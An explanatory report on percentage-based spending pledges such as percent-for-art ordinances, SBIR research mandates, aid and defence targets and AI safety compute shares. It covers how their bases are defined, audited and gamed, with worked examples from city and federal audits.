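# Percentage-based pledges: how they are defined, audited and gamed

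## What is a percentage-based pledge, and why promise a share?

A percentage-based pledge is a promise, or a legal duty, to spend a fixed share of a larger sum on a stated purpose. The larger sum may be a person's salary, a company's profit, the cost of a building or a country's income.

There are several kinds of percentage-based pledge. Percent-for-art laws, such as the one behind Portland's public art programme, reserve a share of public construction budgets for artworks. Research mandates require an agency or company to spend a set share of its budget or sales on research. Companies promise shares of sales or profit to good causes, and India has made such spending compulsory for its larger firms. Governments commit to spending set shares on foreign aid, defence and health. Most recently, AI companies have begun to promise or report what share of their computing power ("compute") goes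 to AI safety research.

### The formula

The arithmetic takes one line:

amount owed = rate × denominator

The denominator, or base, is the quantity the payer has promised a share of. The numerator is the spending that counts towards the pledge. The payer has kept the pledge if the numerator divided by the denominator is at least the promised rate. A complete pledge also names a period, usually a year, and a purpose, which determines what spending counts.

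How much a percentage-based pledge requires depends on how it defines income and giving. Giving What We Can, an organisation that promotes charitable giving, runs a pledge whose members publicly commit to give 10% of their income to effective charities. Its *The 10% Pledge* counts 11,222 members. Someone in Britain who earns £60,000 takes home roughly £45,000, so a tenth is £6,000 of pre-tax income or about £4,500 of post-tax income. Giving What We Can's *Is the income Pledge based on pre-tax income or post-tax income?* recommends using pre-tax income if the donor gets tax relief on the gift and accepts post-tax income if the donor does not. Under Gift Aid, a British scheme, a charity reclaims basic-rate tax on a donation, and a member who reports pre-tax income may count the reclaimed tax towards the pledge. That member can reach £6,000 by paying £4,800 and counting the £1,200 the charity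 reclaims.

Nobody in this example has acted deceptively. The organisation asks members to follow the spirit of the pledge and use their judgement in odd cases. This is reasonable advice for a private donor, but it offers weaker protection when the payer is a ministry or a company with a reason to prefer the smaller number.

### Why promise a share

Unlike a fixed sum, a share of income rises automatically as prices rise and the payer gets richer. In 2010, Britain committed itself to spend 0.7% of gross national income on overseas aid from 2013. Because national income grew, it had to spend 3.7% more in 2015 than in 2014 to stay on target, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the Official Development Assistance target* (2017).

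Shares also allow comparison between payers of very different size. Luxembourg can spend the same percentage on defence as the United States, though its budget will never be as large. NATO, the Western military alliance, has reported its members' defence spending under a common definition since 1963 to allow such comparisons. Even Clemens and Moss (2005), whose *Ghost of 0.7%* is a hostile history of the aid target, accept that aid as a share of national income is a fair guide to a government's priorities and arguably to its generosity.

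A share also lets the recipient avoid the yearly budget fight. Bahl and Wallace's *Intergovernmental Transfers* compares how central governments fund local ones. Local governments with a claim to a fixed share of national taxes can plan with some confidence. Where the centre decides afresh each year, the transfer competes with the ministries' requests and is easy to cut. If the payer resets the percentage every year, the recipient still faces a yearly negotiation. Russia stated its main regional fund as a percentage of central revenue but chose the percentage annually, and it fell from 15% in 1996 to 13% in 1999.

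Promising a share gives the recipient more security but the payer less flexibility. A government in deficit still owes the share, and money reserved for one purpose can't be used for an emergency elsewhere. Resolve to Save Lives (2026), a health organisation, describes the same trade-off for taxes reserved for health, which provide steadier funding but leave the treasury less room to respond to a crisis.

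### What a share leaves out

A payer's income is a poor guide to how much money a problem requires. Britain's 0.7% aid target comes from economists' estimates in the early 1960s of how much foreign capital poor countries needed to grow. Clemens and Moss reconstructed the calculation for the poorest countries using 1963 figures. Those countries had a combined output of $98.5 billion. If each dollar of output takes $3.50 of capital, growth of 6% requires investment of $98.5 billion × 3.5 × 0.06, or about $20.7 billion. Domestic savings supplied $12.9 billion, leaving a gap of $7.8 billion, equal to 0.64% of rich countries' output. For all developing countries the gap was about 1%. Official aid then made up two thirds to three quarters of capital flows, which led to an aid target of about 0.7%.

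The same method applied to 2003 gives an aid target of 0.01% for the poorest countries, because those countries saved more, rich countries had grown much richer and private capital had overtaken aid. Clemens and Moss do not recommend 0.01%, because they regard the growth model as discredited and the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Assuming $4 of capital per dollar of output, for example, raises it to 0.05%. They object that the rate stayed the same for four decades while every number used to derive it changed. They argue that one has to study Ghana, not the size of the French economy, to learn what Ghana needs.

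A percentage pledge also passes every shock in the base on to the amount given. British national income fell by 5.9% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. *Management of the official development assistance spending target* (2025), by ICAI, the watchdog for British aid, records that the aid department took about £2.5 billion out of its plans during the year because forecasts were even worse than the eventual fall. The department then settled on a cut of £1.43 billion, or 9%, although poor countries' need for help had hardly fallen by that much.

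The ratio can change even if the payer holds its spending steady. A country that spends 18 on defence out of an output of 1,000 is at 1.8%; if output falls to 900, the same spending is 2%. The Atlantic Council's *Rethink and Replace Two Percent* (2020) treated the pandemic slump as fatal to NATO's old target of 2% of gross domestic product (GDP). Growth can also cause a payer to miss its target. War on the Rocks notes that Poland and Romania missed 2% in 2017 because their economies grew faster than expected.

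Some designs soften the swings. The Philippines bases its transfers to local governments on revenue collected three years earlier, so both sides know the figure in advance, although a slump in revenue still lowers the transfers three years later. The National Audit Office's *Managing the Official Development Assistance target* (2015) suggested that Parliament consider a rolling three-year average for aid.

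Whatever its base, a percentage-based pledge still has the weakness that it measures spending rather than results. In a paper summarised by Carnegie Europe (2015), Jan Techau objected that 2% of GDP indicates little about military capability and has no clear link to the threats the allies face. According to War on the Rocks, Greece met the target with a budget that went mostly on salaries and pensions, while France missed it but fought alongside American forces in Syria, Iraq and North Africa.

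Still, a crude spending target can give leverage over what the spending produces. NATO also assigns each member particular forces to provide, and a member that wants to refuse an assignment needs the support of at least one other ally. A country below the 2% spending target struggles to get that support, according to War on the Rocks. The percentage gives this leverage only because members also have a second, more exact target.

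### Four ways to reach the number

Suppose a company has sales of £1,000 million, gives £6 million a year to charity and pledges 1% of sales. It owes £10 million and is £4 million short. It can close the gap in the following ways (figures in £ million).

| What the company does | Counted giving | Base | Reported share | New money for charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% | 0 |
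| Gives more | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 4 |
| Relabels 4 of existing sports sponsorship as charity | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 0 |
| Leaves 400 of overseas sales out of the base | 6 | 600 | 1% | 0 |
| Pays 4 of next year's gifts in December | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 0 over the two years |

When the pledged amount is part of the total it is measured against, as with a share of a budget, raising the share with new money takes slightly more than it first appears, because the new money also enlarges the total. A ministry that spends 60 out of 1,000 on research can reach 10% by moving 40 from other work, but it would need 44.4 in new money.

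Loose definitions make relabelling easier, which means counting existing or unrelated spending towards a pledge without changing what anyone does. Brazilian law requires states to put at least 12% of their budgets into health. *Earmarking for Health*, a 2017 review by Cashin, Sparkes and Bloom for the World Health Organization, reports that states interpreted "health" broadly, which left less money for the public health system. Payers can also openly expand what counts towards the percentage. In *The Hague Summit Declaration* (2025), NATO allies agreed to count direct contributions to Ukraine's defence as their own defence spending.

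Local officials in China shrank the base on which their payments were calculated. They owed the central government a share of the taxes they collected, and Bahl and Wallace describe how the officials moved revenue into accounts outside the budget, where the sharing rule did not apply. Some estimates put the diverted money at half the amount that stayed in the budget. A base can also change without any manipulation. After British statisticians revised their method of calculating national income, the aid department published four versions of its 2013 result, from 0.67% to 0.72%, all for the same spending.

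Moving payments between years is the mildest of these devices, and a company can't keep doing it for long. The company in the table starts its second year with £2 million of planned gifts left but must show £10 million. It would have to bring forward £8 million from its third year, when it plans to give only £6 million.

In 2013 Britain's aid department used the timing of payments both to raise and to lower its total for the year. Spending ran late, and 40% of the year's total fell in November and December. Part of that was promissory notes, binding commitments that count as aid on the day they are issued, typically two years before the recipient cashes them. When forecasts in early December began to point to an overshoot, the department arranged for its investment arm, CDC, to hold back a £50 million payment until January. Devex's *No smoking gun* rightly objected to newspapers that read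 the audit as proof of waste. The auditors did not find waste, but they had not assessed the value for money of individual changes, and they did find that the rush limited the department to activities that could take the cash before the year ended.

### Additionality

Even the row in which the company gives more proves less than it seems to. If the directors had already decided to raise donations to £10 million, the pledge cost them nothing and charity gained nothing from it. Additionality is the extent to which a pledge causes spending that would not otherwise have happened:

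additional spending = spending with the pledge − spending without it

The last term, what the payer would have spent without the pledge, can only be estimated, and last year's spending is a poor estimate of it. Spending may rise for reasons unrelated to the pledge, or stay flat because the pledge prevented cuts.

The guess is harder with budgets because money is fungible: one pound can replace another. A government can reserve £100 million of tobacco tax for hospitals and withdraw £100 million of general revenue from the same hospitals. Cashin and colleagues conclude that such offsets are likely and that reserving money for health rarely leads to a large, lasting increase in the priority health receives. They call the evidence scant and cite exceptions, including South Africa's response to HIV.

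British aid looks like a better case for additionality than most. The government raised the aid department's budget by a third in 2013–14 while cutting most others. It is hard to believe that aid would have escaped the cuts, let alone grown so fast, without the 0.7% commitment.

### Duties, minimums and stocks

Pledges with the same percentage can bind the payer very differently, and what a legal duty adds to a promise depends on what happens when the payer defaults. The 10% Pledge is voluntary; the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective giving, describes it as non-binding and as a way to hold oneself to a plan. Britain's aid target has been a statutory duty since 2015, but the Act's only remedy is that a minister who misses the target must explain the failure to Parliament. The government made its statement and cut aid to 0.5% in 2021, and it plans to reach 0.3% by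 2027. In the Philippines, local governments were entitled to 40% of the relevant taxes but received about 12% on average between 1995 and 1999, by one calculation that Bahl and Wallace cite.

A target, unlike a minimum, gives the payer a reason to stop on reaching it. Britain treated 0.7% as both a floor and a ceiling, with a margin of roughly £100 million either way, so officials worried about an overshoot delayed a payment. Softer pledges call only for progress towards a figure. The 1970 United Nations resolution that adopted 0.7% called for "best efforts", and Clemens and Moss found no government that had promised in a UN forum to reach it. NATO's current commitment of 5% of GDP by 2035 combines "at least" 3.5% for core defence with "up to" 1.5% for related spending such as protecting infrastructure. Read literally, "up to" caps the related spending a member may count, and only the 5%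 total makes the 1.5% an obligation.

The last distinction is between a stock, which is a quantity that exists at one moment, such as savings in a bank, and a flow, which arrives over a period, such as a salary. Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge* lets members pledge a percentage of income or of wealth. For someone with £60,000 of annual income and £1 million of assets, 10% is either £6,000 every year or £100,000 once.

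If a company pledges a share of a fixed stock and then grows fast, the pledged amount soon becomes a small share of the whole. Suppose a company owns 100 units of compute and promises 20 of them to safety research. If its holdings triple every year, those 20 units make up 6.7% of the total after one year, 2.2% after two and about 0.25% after four, even though the company has kept its promise. OpenAI used a fixed base in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which pledged 20% of "the compute we've secured to date". Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples every year.

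EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports an estimate by Anthropic, a rival AI company, that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. The figure describes a flow, because it covers compute used over a period, and Anthropic reported it as a measurement, not a promise. A promised share would grow or shrink with the company, so a research team that wants certainty might reasonably prefer the 20 units.

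## How do percent-for-art laws define their base, and can auditors check it?

San Francisco has applied a percent-for-art law to its own construction projects since 1969. Seattle followed in 1973 and was among the first American cities to do so, according to the City of Seattle's *Public Art*. Portland, New York and San José passed similar laws between 1980 and 1984.

Some cities have since widened the base, raised the rate, or both. Portland's original 1% applied only to city buildings. In 1989 the council added parks, streets and utilities, and raised the rate to 1.33% to pay for maintenance, administration and education. It raised the rate again, to 2%, in 2006. San José doubled its rate from 1% to 2% in 1988. San Francisco has also required 1% from the developers of large downtown buildings since 1985.

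Construction is a harder base to measure than it looks, because the budget, the estimate before bidding, the winning bid and the final bill are four different numbers. A city can also leave parts of any of them out.

### One library under five ordinances

San Francisco's *Art Enrichment Ordinance* sets the art budget at 2% of a project's "gross estimated construction cost", meaning the expected price of the construction contract. This base includes built-in fixtures but excludes movable property, the contingency reserve for unforeseen costs, and the art itself. A department adds the 2% before it requests funding for the project.

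Berkeley uses a larger base. Under the Berkeley Municipal Code's *Public Art Fund Allocation* (2022), the city sets aside 1.75% of the estimated budgets of its capital projects, minus the pay of city employees who support them. The Berkeley Municipal Code's *Definitions* (2022) define construction cost almost word for word as San Francisco does, but the clause that sets the rate refers to budgets instead.

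Lynnwood, Washington, takes 1% of "total project cost" under the Lynnwood Municipal Code's *Appropriations from municipal construction projects for works of art*. Atlanta takes 1.5% of "eligible funds", which it defines as public money spent on construction, not on architects, engineers, land or interest. Atlanta's wording appears in *Percent for Art Policy Examples*, a collection of other cities' laws on the website of Park City, Utah. Portland's old code, reprinted in the Portland City Auditor's *Percent for Art Program* (2005), required 1.33% and excluded costs such as design, administration, land and contingency.

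Suppose a city budgets $12 million of its own money for a library: $9 million for the construction contract, $1 million for contingencies, $1.5 million for outside designers and $0.5 million for city staff pay.

| Ordinance | Rate | Base | Art money |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 2% | $9 million | $180,000 |
| Berkeley | 1.75% | $11.5 million | $201,250 |
| Atlanta | 1.5% | $9 million | $135,000 |
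| Portland in 2005 | 1.33% | $9 million | $119,700 |
| Lynnwood | 1% | $12 million | $120,000 |

Berkeley has a lower rate than San Francisco but raises more, and Lynnwood's 1% raises slightly more than Portland's 1.33%. These results assume the broadest reading of Berkeley's "budgets" and Lynnwood's "total project cost". If Berkeley's officials excluded design and contingency from the budget, the library would owe $157,500.

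Exemptions matter as much as the rate. Berkeley exempts roof replacements, earthquake strengthening, vehicles and computers, unless some of this work is part of a larger project. It also exempts any project with more than half its cost underground. A $10 million project owes $175,000 if $4.9 million of the work is underground, but nothing if $5.1 million is. Minimum project sizes create a similar all-or-nothing cutoff. Portland's minimum in 2005 was $100,000 and San José's was $500,000, while the Bellingham Municipal Code's *One percent for art program established* (2015) applies only to projects above $2 million. A department with a project just over the minimum has a reason to split it or move costs out of it.

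New York lowers the rate as projects grow, which avoids the cliff at the top of the range. The San Francisco Budget and Legislative Analyst's *Review of Public Art Programs* (2015) describes the formula as at least 1% of the first $20 million and at least 0.5% of the rest, with a cap of $400,000 per commission. Before the cap, the minimum for a $100 million courthouse is $600,000, or 0.6%.

Some laws that look like percentage duties set no minimum. Philadelphia's ordinance, in the Park City collection, devotes an amount "not to exceed one per cent" of a construction contract to art, so a token sum would satisfy it. Metro (2025), the regional government around Portland, describes its 1% as a goal. The preamble to Park City's *Resolution Amending the Public Art Advisory Board and Public Art Policies* (2020) states that the council "shall appropriate" 1% of capital project funds, but the attached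 policy lists 1% for art as one of six "suggested possible methods" of funding. *An Ordinance Amending Section 2-8-21, Public Art Advisory Board* (2025) replaced the city's earlier resolutions on the board's policies and contains no percentage. An auditor could not find Park City in breach of either the 2020 or the 2025 version.

### Portland's $200,000 project

In 2005 Portland's city council suspected that the Regional Arts and Culture Council, the non-profit that runs the city's public art programme, was not receiving all the money it should. The city's auditors planned to estimate how much several years of projects should have contributed and compare the total with what the arts council had received. They abandoned the calculation because it needed too many assumptions, and used a hypothetical project to illustrate the problem.

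The Portland City Auditor asked which base a project manager should use for a $200,000 project. A city bond and a state grant each pay for half of it. Design costs $50,000 and construction costs $150,000. The rate is 1.33% and the threshold is $100,000. State grants are exempt, and design costs do not count. The auditor did not publish the sums that would result from each base.

| Reading | Base | Art money |
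|---|---|---|
| All project costs count | $200,000 | $2,660 |
| All construction counts, whoever pays for it | $150,000 | $1,995 |
| The whole bond counts, and none of the grant | $100,000 | $1,330 |
| The grant pays only for construction, and only bond-funded construction counts | $50,000 | nothing |

The first reading contradicts the code, but one manager told the auditors he understood the percentage to come out of total project costs. The second and third readings each apply one of the code's two exclusions and leave out the other.

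The last reading excludes both grant money and design costs from the base. If the state allows its grant to pay only for construction, the grant covers $100,000 of the construction bill, and the bond pays the remaining $50,000 of construction and all $50,000 of design. The base is then only the $50,000 of construction paid by the bond, which is below the threshold, so the duty does not apply.

Suppose instead that the grant can pay for anything, and the manager uses it for the design and for $50,000 of construction. The bond now pays for $100,000 of construction, and the project owes $1,330. The building and the money are the same in both cases, so a manager who chooses which account pays which bill can decide whether the project owes anything.

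Even the threshold is open to dispute. The auditors compared it with the allowable costs, which means the bureau owes nothing. However, the code defines an eligible project as one to which the city bureau contributes at least $100,000, and the bond is exactly $100,000. On this reading, the project qualifies, and the bureau owes 1.33% of the $50,000 that remains after subtracting design costs, or $665.

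When the auditors showed the example to project managers, some said they would allocate as much as they could and see what happened. One said "there are no good rules available". The sums in the example are small, but the same questions arose on real projects, which together sent the arts council $1.13 million over four years.

### Money that cannot buy art

Cities usually exclude money with legal limits on its use, such as the state grant, from the base. San Francisco applies its 2% only to eligible construction costs where a funder or a law restricts the rest. Seattle takes its 1% from an "eligible fund", one whose terms do not rule out spending on art. If a federal grant that forbids spending on art pays $4 million of the library's $9 million contract, San Francisco's allocation for art falls from $180,000 to $100,000. The city can still truthfully report 2%, although art receives 1.1%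 of the full construction cost.

In Seattle, Rud Okeson and other customers of Seattle City Light, the city-owned power utility, sued over such a limit on behalf of everyone who paid the utility's bills. From 2000 to 2003, the city's arts office had spent about $2.8 million of the utility's money under the 1% rule. Some of it paid for art in City Light's own buildings, but most went to works for the general public, such as Wave Rave Cave and Salmon in the City.

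In *Okeson v. City of Seattle* (2005), Judge Coleman of the Washington Court of Appeals held that the city could spend its electric utility's money only on activities with a "sufficiently close nexus" to supplying electricity. Washington cities may run electric utilities because a state statute allows it, and they do so as businesses, not governments. Art for the common good of all is a government function, so the city could not pay for it through electricity bills. The court left in place the trial court's order that the city repay the utility from its general fund for art that lacked this nexus.

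The city argued that a utility has wide business discretion and that the disputed works served practical purposes by teaching people to save energy or making up for ugly poles and wires nearby. The state's Supreme Court had earlier let Tacoma spend utility money on conservation because saving power frees up supply, so Coleman accepted art that taught conservation, along with art in City Light's own offices and customer service areas. But the city had offered only general statements about how the disputed works taught anything. The court upheld a ban on using conservation as a pretext for any project "merely because it mentions salmon", as well as bans on paying for art in other departments' offices, for travelling exhibitions and for works meant mainly to improve City Light's image.

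The trial judge had gone further and removed City Light from the ordinance, which would have excluded its construction budget from the base of the 1%. The appeal court reversed that part, so City Light's projects stayed in the base, but the appeal ruling limited what the money could buy.

City Light still contributes, and the city expects about $285,000 from it this year, out of $3.39 million from all departments, according to the Seattle Office of Arts & Culture's *Municipal Art Plan 2026* (2026). The arts office keeps 20% of the total for overheads, which leaves $2.72 million for art projects and the cost of managing them. City Light's continuing projects include $200,000 for a sculpture garden in Ballard and $250,000 for a "Tiny Homes Village", but the plan doesn't link either one to electricity. The city may well have recorded its reasons elsewhere, but a customer can't use the plan to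 check whether the projects meet the legal test.

Portland's city code exempts sewer funds from the base to protect ratepayers. The sewer bureau still chose to pay for art when it built offices and pump stations, though it had no written policy of its own for doing so. City attorneys had advised that the payments were lawful if the art was "connected with" the sewer system and the bureau documented the connection first. The Portland City Auditor's *Percent for Art* (2011) reports that the bureau had no such documents from before the payments.

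### Estimated or actual cost

Cities like to bring artists in early, while the architect can still make room for the art, so they have to set the art budget from an estimate of the building's cost, often long before anyone knows the final figure.

In 2001 San José's city engineers estimated that an animal shelter would cost $9.1 million and set aside 2%, or $182,000, for art. When bids came in the next year, the cost had risen to $12.237 million, 2% of which is $244,740. The city did not add the missing $62,740, so the art received about 1.5% of the new price. *An Audit of the Public Art Program* (San José City Auditor, 2005) attributes the gap to a rule that raised the art budget only after a "deliberate decision" to change the size or nature of a project, not because of inflation or bad estimates.

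The engineers replied that the artist was already at work and that extra money would have complicated the job. That is a fair point, but the city's arts office noted that rising construction costs can also make the art more expensive.

Lynnwood calculates its 1% later, when it awards the contract, so a similar rule would have included the shelter's increase. The sum then stays fixed even if the city orders changes. If a $10 million project grows to $11 million during construction, Lynnwood still pays $100,000, or 0.91% of the final cost. This gives the artist a firm budget that the city doesn't have to reopen. Ketchum, Idaho, uses "actual cost" instead. That is the most accurate base, but nobody knows it for certain until the building is finished, when it is too late to design the art into the walls.

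Estimates can also be too high. During the construction slump around 2010, Portland's projects often cost less than planned. Under city guidelines, bureaus were supposed to deduct any overpayment from later art payments, because the arts council might already have spent the money. The transportation bureau made no deductions, so on some projects the city paid more than it owed. Bureau staff objected that they would spend their time chasing trivial amounts, and proposed a minimum size for corrections. Such a minimum seems sensible, provided it applies to underpayments as well as overpayments.

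Seattle now plans with an estimate but bills on actual spending, at least for its two utilities. The Seattle Office of Arts & Culture assumes the utilities will complete 75% of their planned work, then bills them each quarter based on what they spend. City Light's estimate of $284,811 implies about $38 million of planned eligible construction. If the utility completed the whole plan, it would owe about $380,000. If it completed less than 75%, it would owe less than the estimate, without renegotiation.

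### Who checks the figures

Portland's auditors found in 2005 that the city's published capital plan did not give each project's total budget, or enough detail to separate exempt money from the rest. This was a more basic problem than the choice between estimates and final costs. The plan also left out the art contributions, which the code required the city to include. No central office supervised the programme. Staff at the arts council told the auditors that they sometimes learned of projects from the newspaper, by word of mouth or by driving past them. More often, a project manager contacted them with the amount they would get, and they rarely had a chance to compare it with the project's budget.

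Several managers did not know about the $100,000 threshold and assumed that every public project owed money. Others thought that only new construction counted, although the code also covered remodelling. Because these mistakes could lead to overpayment or underpayment, the audit could not confirm the council's suspicion that the arts council was getting too little, or rule out that some projects had paid too much.

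By 2011 Portland had a standard form and written guidelines for calculating each contribution. The guidelines made the finance office responsible for verifying the forms. Finance staff told the Portland City Auditor that they reviewed the forms "at a high level" but did not verify the eligible costs, because they did not know the projects well enough. They thought the arts council and the bureaus should do it, but the arts council relied on the finance office. The form had made the arithmetic clearer, but nobody checked the numbers entered on it. The arts council was also still learning of some of the city development agency's projects from press releases.

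San José's records were better, and its auditors could identify specific errors. The city manager may exempt projects that few people will see but must notify the city's Arts Commission, and had not done so. One unreported exemption covered $70 million of work at a water treatment plant, where 2% would have been $1.4 million. That exemption was probably justified, since most of the work was underground and away from the public. But two street projects should have contributed $29,040 and $56,720, because the code expressly lists streetscapes as public places.

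Departments also cut art budgets after the city had set them. The council approved a plan to spend $5 million on art at the new City Hall, but the adopted budget contained $4 million. By the time the art staff noticed, in March 2003, they had committed $3.65 million to a fountain and the streetscape. They lost the $550,000 meant for a collection of work by local artists, the $50,000 for a gallery and more than half the money for administration.

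In 2003 the police department tried something closer to relabelling when it proposed moving $77,527 from the art budget of a new police station to a driver-training course, for "artistic and decorative fencing". The course needed a screen anyway, because police cars with flashing lights could distract drivers on the highway next to it, so the art money would have paid at least partly for something the department had to build.

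Provo, Utah, has a partial safeguard against this problem. Under the Provo Municipal Code, artistic features already planned for a project can reduce the 1% it owes, but nobody may then remove or substantially change them without a review by the city's Arts Council. The rule stops a builder from claiming credit for a mural and later dropping it, but still allows credit for a mural that would have been there anyway.

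San José's auditors also tried to check the 2% on all 36 publicly funded art projects. The city produced cost sheets for 31 but could find none for the other five, all parks. Art staff had also moved money between projects, combining the budgets of several small parks to pay for larger works elsewhere. The code allowed this, but staff had not kept full records of the transfers, so the budget office had wrong figures for some projects.

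The best result came from San Francisco, where the Budget and Legislative Analyst picked 16 city projects at random in 2015 and found the calculations and approvals for every one. Staff must present each art budget to the Arts Commission, which creates a record. But under the 1% rule for private developers, only one project file since 2005 contained receipts or invoices, and the analysts had to record total spending on the art in 16 completed developments as "unknown". They saw no sign that planners had failed to enforce the rule, but without receipts they had little means of checking whether a developer had spent the full 1%.

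Even the clean result for city projects doesn't rule out projects that owed art money and contributed nothing, because the analysts sampled only projects where the city had already installed art. Such missing projects had been the problem in Portland and San José. To find them, an auditor needs a list of every construction project. San José began to build one in late 2004, with a budget database in which staff must explain any construction project over $500,000 that has no art money.

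## How are research spending mandates calculated and policed?

Before officials can calculate a share for research, they have to decide which of thousands of grants, contracts and salaries count as research. An art budget doesn't require this step because it is based on a building's contract price.

The longest-running mandate of this kind is the United States' Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), which Congress created in 1982 to reserve part of federal agencies' research money for small companies. Congress added the Small Business Technology Transfer programme (STTR) in 1992 to fund small companies working with universities and other research institutions. Agencies committed $4.4 billion through SBIR and $662 million through STTR in fiscal year 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026).

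### A share of research done outside the agency

An agency whose extramural research budget exceeds $100 million must spend at least 3.2% of it on SBIR. If that budget exceeds $1 billion, the agency must also spend at least 0.45% of it on STTR. PolicyRisk's *§638 Research and Development* (2026), a copy of the statute, defines the extramural budget as everything the agency obligates for research, minus what it obligates for work by its own employees in government-run facilities. To obligate money is to make a binding commitment to pay it, for example by signing a contract.

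Suppose an agency has $10 billion for research and spends $4 billion of it in-house.

| Base | Size | SBIR (3.2%) | STTR (0.45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research | $10 billion | $320 million | $45 million |
| Extramural research | $6 billion | $192 million | $27 million |
| Extramural research after exempting another $1 billion | $5 billion | $160 million | $22.5 million |

Congress left in-house work out of the base because outside companies can't do it. It also exempted some outside work, including the Department of Energy's programmes for nuclear weapons and naval reactors. Every $1 billion exempted reduces SBIR money for small companies by $32 million.

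The law is stricter about the numerator. Only awards made through SBIR's own competitions count towards the 3.2%, so an agency can't count its ordinary contracts with small companies. This blocks the easiest form of relabelling. But an agency can still use SBIR to fund a project it would otherwise have bought from the same company under an ordinary contract, in which case the company gains little from the mandate.

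Congress originally barred agencies from spending SBIR money on running the programme. It has since let them use up to 3% for administration and outreach and another 2% for security checks on applicants. For the agency in the table, the two allowances total up to $9.6 million of the $192 million.

### Missed minimums

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared what agencies spent from 2006 to 2011 with what they said they were required to spend. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2013) reports that eight of the eleven SBIR agencies and four of the five STTR agencies did not consistently meet their minimums. The Department of Defense, the Department of Transportation and NASA each met the SBIR minimum in only two of the six years.

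Over the six years, the agencies spent $13.04 billion on SBIR, 0.6% less than the combined requirement of $13.12 billion. NASA missed its minimum in four of those years but still spent slightly more than it was required to over the whole period. Agencies often have two years to commit research money, and several carried SBIR funds into the next year. That breaks the law, which sets a minimum for every year, but it harmed small companies much less than the number of missed years suggests.

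The 0.6% figure overstates the agencies' compliance, however, because each agency calculated its own requirement. The Department of Transportation left out the Federal Aviation Administration's research budget and did not answer when GAO asked what legal authority it had to do so. The department reported that it was required to spend $43 million over the six years and had spent $36 million, a shortfall of 16%. The omission had lowered the requirement by $34.7 million, so the department should have spent about $78 million and had spent less than half of that.

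The Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrongly excluded some of their branches, such as the Food and Drug Administration, from the STTR base because each had less than $1 billion of outside research. The threshold applies to the whole department. Under their reading, a department with five branches that each had $900 million of outside research would owe nothing on the $4.5 billion total, when the law requires about $20 million. The exclusions lowered Defense's requirement by only $7.7 million and HHS's by $6.1 million over six years, and HHS spent enough to meet its minimum anyway.

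Agencies also make mistakes that increase the amount they must spend. In 1997 the inspector general of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, found that the foundation's base wrongly included more than $100 million, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1998). At the 2.5% rate then in force, the error raised the foundation's required spending by at least $2.5 million. Only two of the five agencies GAO reviewed had audited their base.

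### A base nobody knows until the year is over

The statute bases the share on money obligated during the year, a figure nobody knows until the year ends. Agencies therefore work from planned budgets, as the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs* explains, although the law does not say they may. Congress makes the forecast harder by passing budgets late. In 2011 many agencies did not learn their final budgets until April, more than six months into the fiscal year. Some programme managers then calculated the requirement from the previous year's spending and others used different methods, so GAO struggled to tell whether the results were correct.

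Managers also gave GAO more ordinary reasons for missing the figure. Awards may not add up to the exact sum, and a company may merge with another during selection and become too big to qualify.

In 2015, eight of the nine agencies that supplied the necessary data met the SBIR minimum. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2017) records that the Department of Defense and the Environmental Protection Agency did not supply it. Defense, the largest spender, had accounted for almost half of all SBIR spending in 2011, so the 2015 results are limited evidence of compliance across the programme as a whole.

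The Small Business Administration, which oversees both programmes, reached a worse verdict for 2018. SSTI's *Majority of participating agencies non-compliant with SBIR spending requirements* lists six of the ten civilian agencies as failing. Against a 3.2% minimum, Health spent 3.18%, Education 3.16%, Agriculture 3.15% and Transportation 1.75%. The number of agencies that failed is a poor guide to the money lost, because on a base of $6 billion, Health's rate would leave small companies $1.2 million short and Transportation's would leave them $87 million short.

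NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency failed a different test. Agencies also report their outside research spending to the National Science Foundation for its statistics, and the Small Business Administration compares the two figures. An agency fails if they differ by more than 15%. This is a simple and clever check, because an agency gains nothing by giving the foundation a low number. But the tolerance is generous enough that an agency with a true base of $6 billion could leave out almost $900 million, reduce its required spending by almost $29 million, and still pass.

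An agency that misses its spending minimum has to explain why and say how it will comply in future. The Small Business Administration reports the results to Congress, often years late. Its report for 2018 arrived in 2021. The Department of Defense sent its 2017 data more than nine months after the deadline.

In 2019 Defense asked Congress to change the calculation, proposing a method that it said would bring it into compliance without effectively changing the amount it had to spend. Since fiscal year 2025, a pilot scheme has required Defense to spend at least 3.25% on SBIR and 0.46% on STTR, measured against its average outside research budget in the two most recent years whose money it has fully obligated. Like the Philippines' three-year lag for local governments, this gives everyone a known base, but small companies get less money when budgets rise quickly. If the average is $60 billion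 and this year's budget is $70 billion, Defense owes $1.95 billion for SBIR, compared with $2.24 billion under the ordinary rule. The higher rate makes up for the lag only if the current budget is no more than about 1.6% above the average.

### What the money buys, and the lapse

Congress has also tried to police the companies. A 2019 study for the Defense Department found that 58% of the department's larger SBIR and STTR awards from 1995 to 2012 had led to sales by 2018. Any sale counted, and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, warn that companies report their own success in such surveys and that successful ones are more likely to respond.

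Some companies win awards year after year but sell little. Under a benchmark created after a 2011 law, a company with at least 16 of the larger awards in ten years had to average $100,000 in sales or outside investment per award, or hold enough patents, before it could apply for new awards. Agencies applied the benchmark once, in 2014, and then struggled to collect and verify the data. The Small Business Administration said it was enforcing the benchmark again from April 2021. In 2022 Congress raised the minimum to $250,000 per award for companies with 50 or more awards and $450,000 for those with more than 100.

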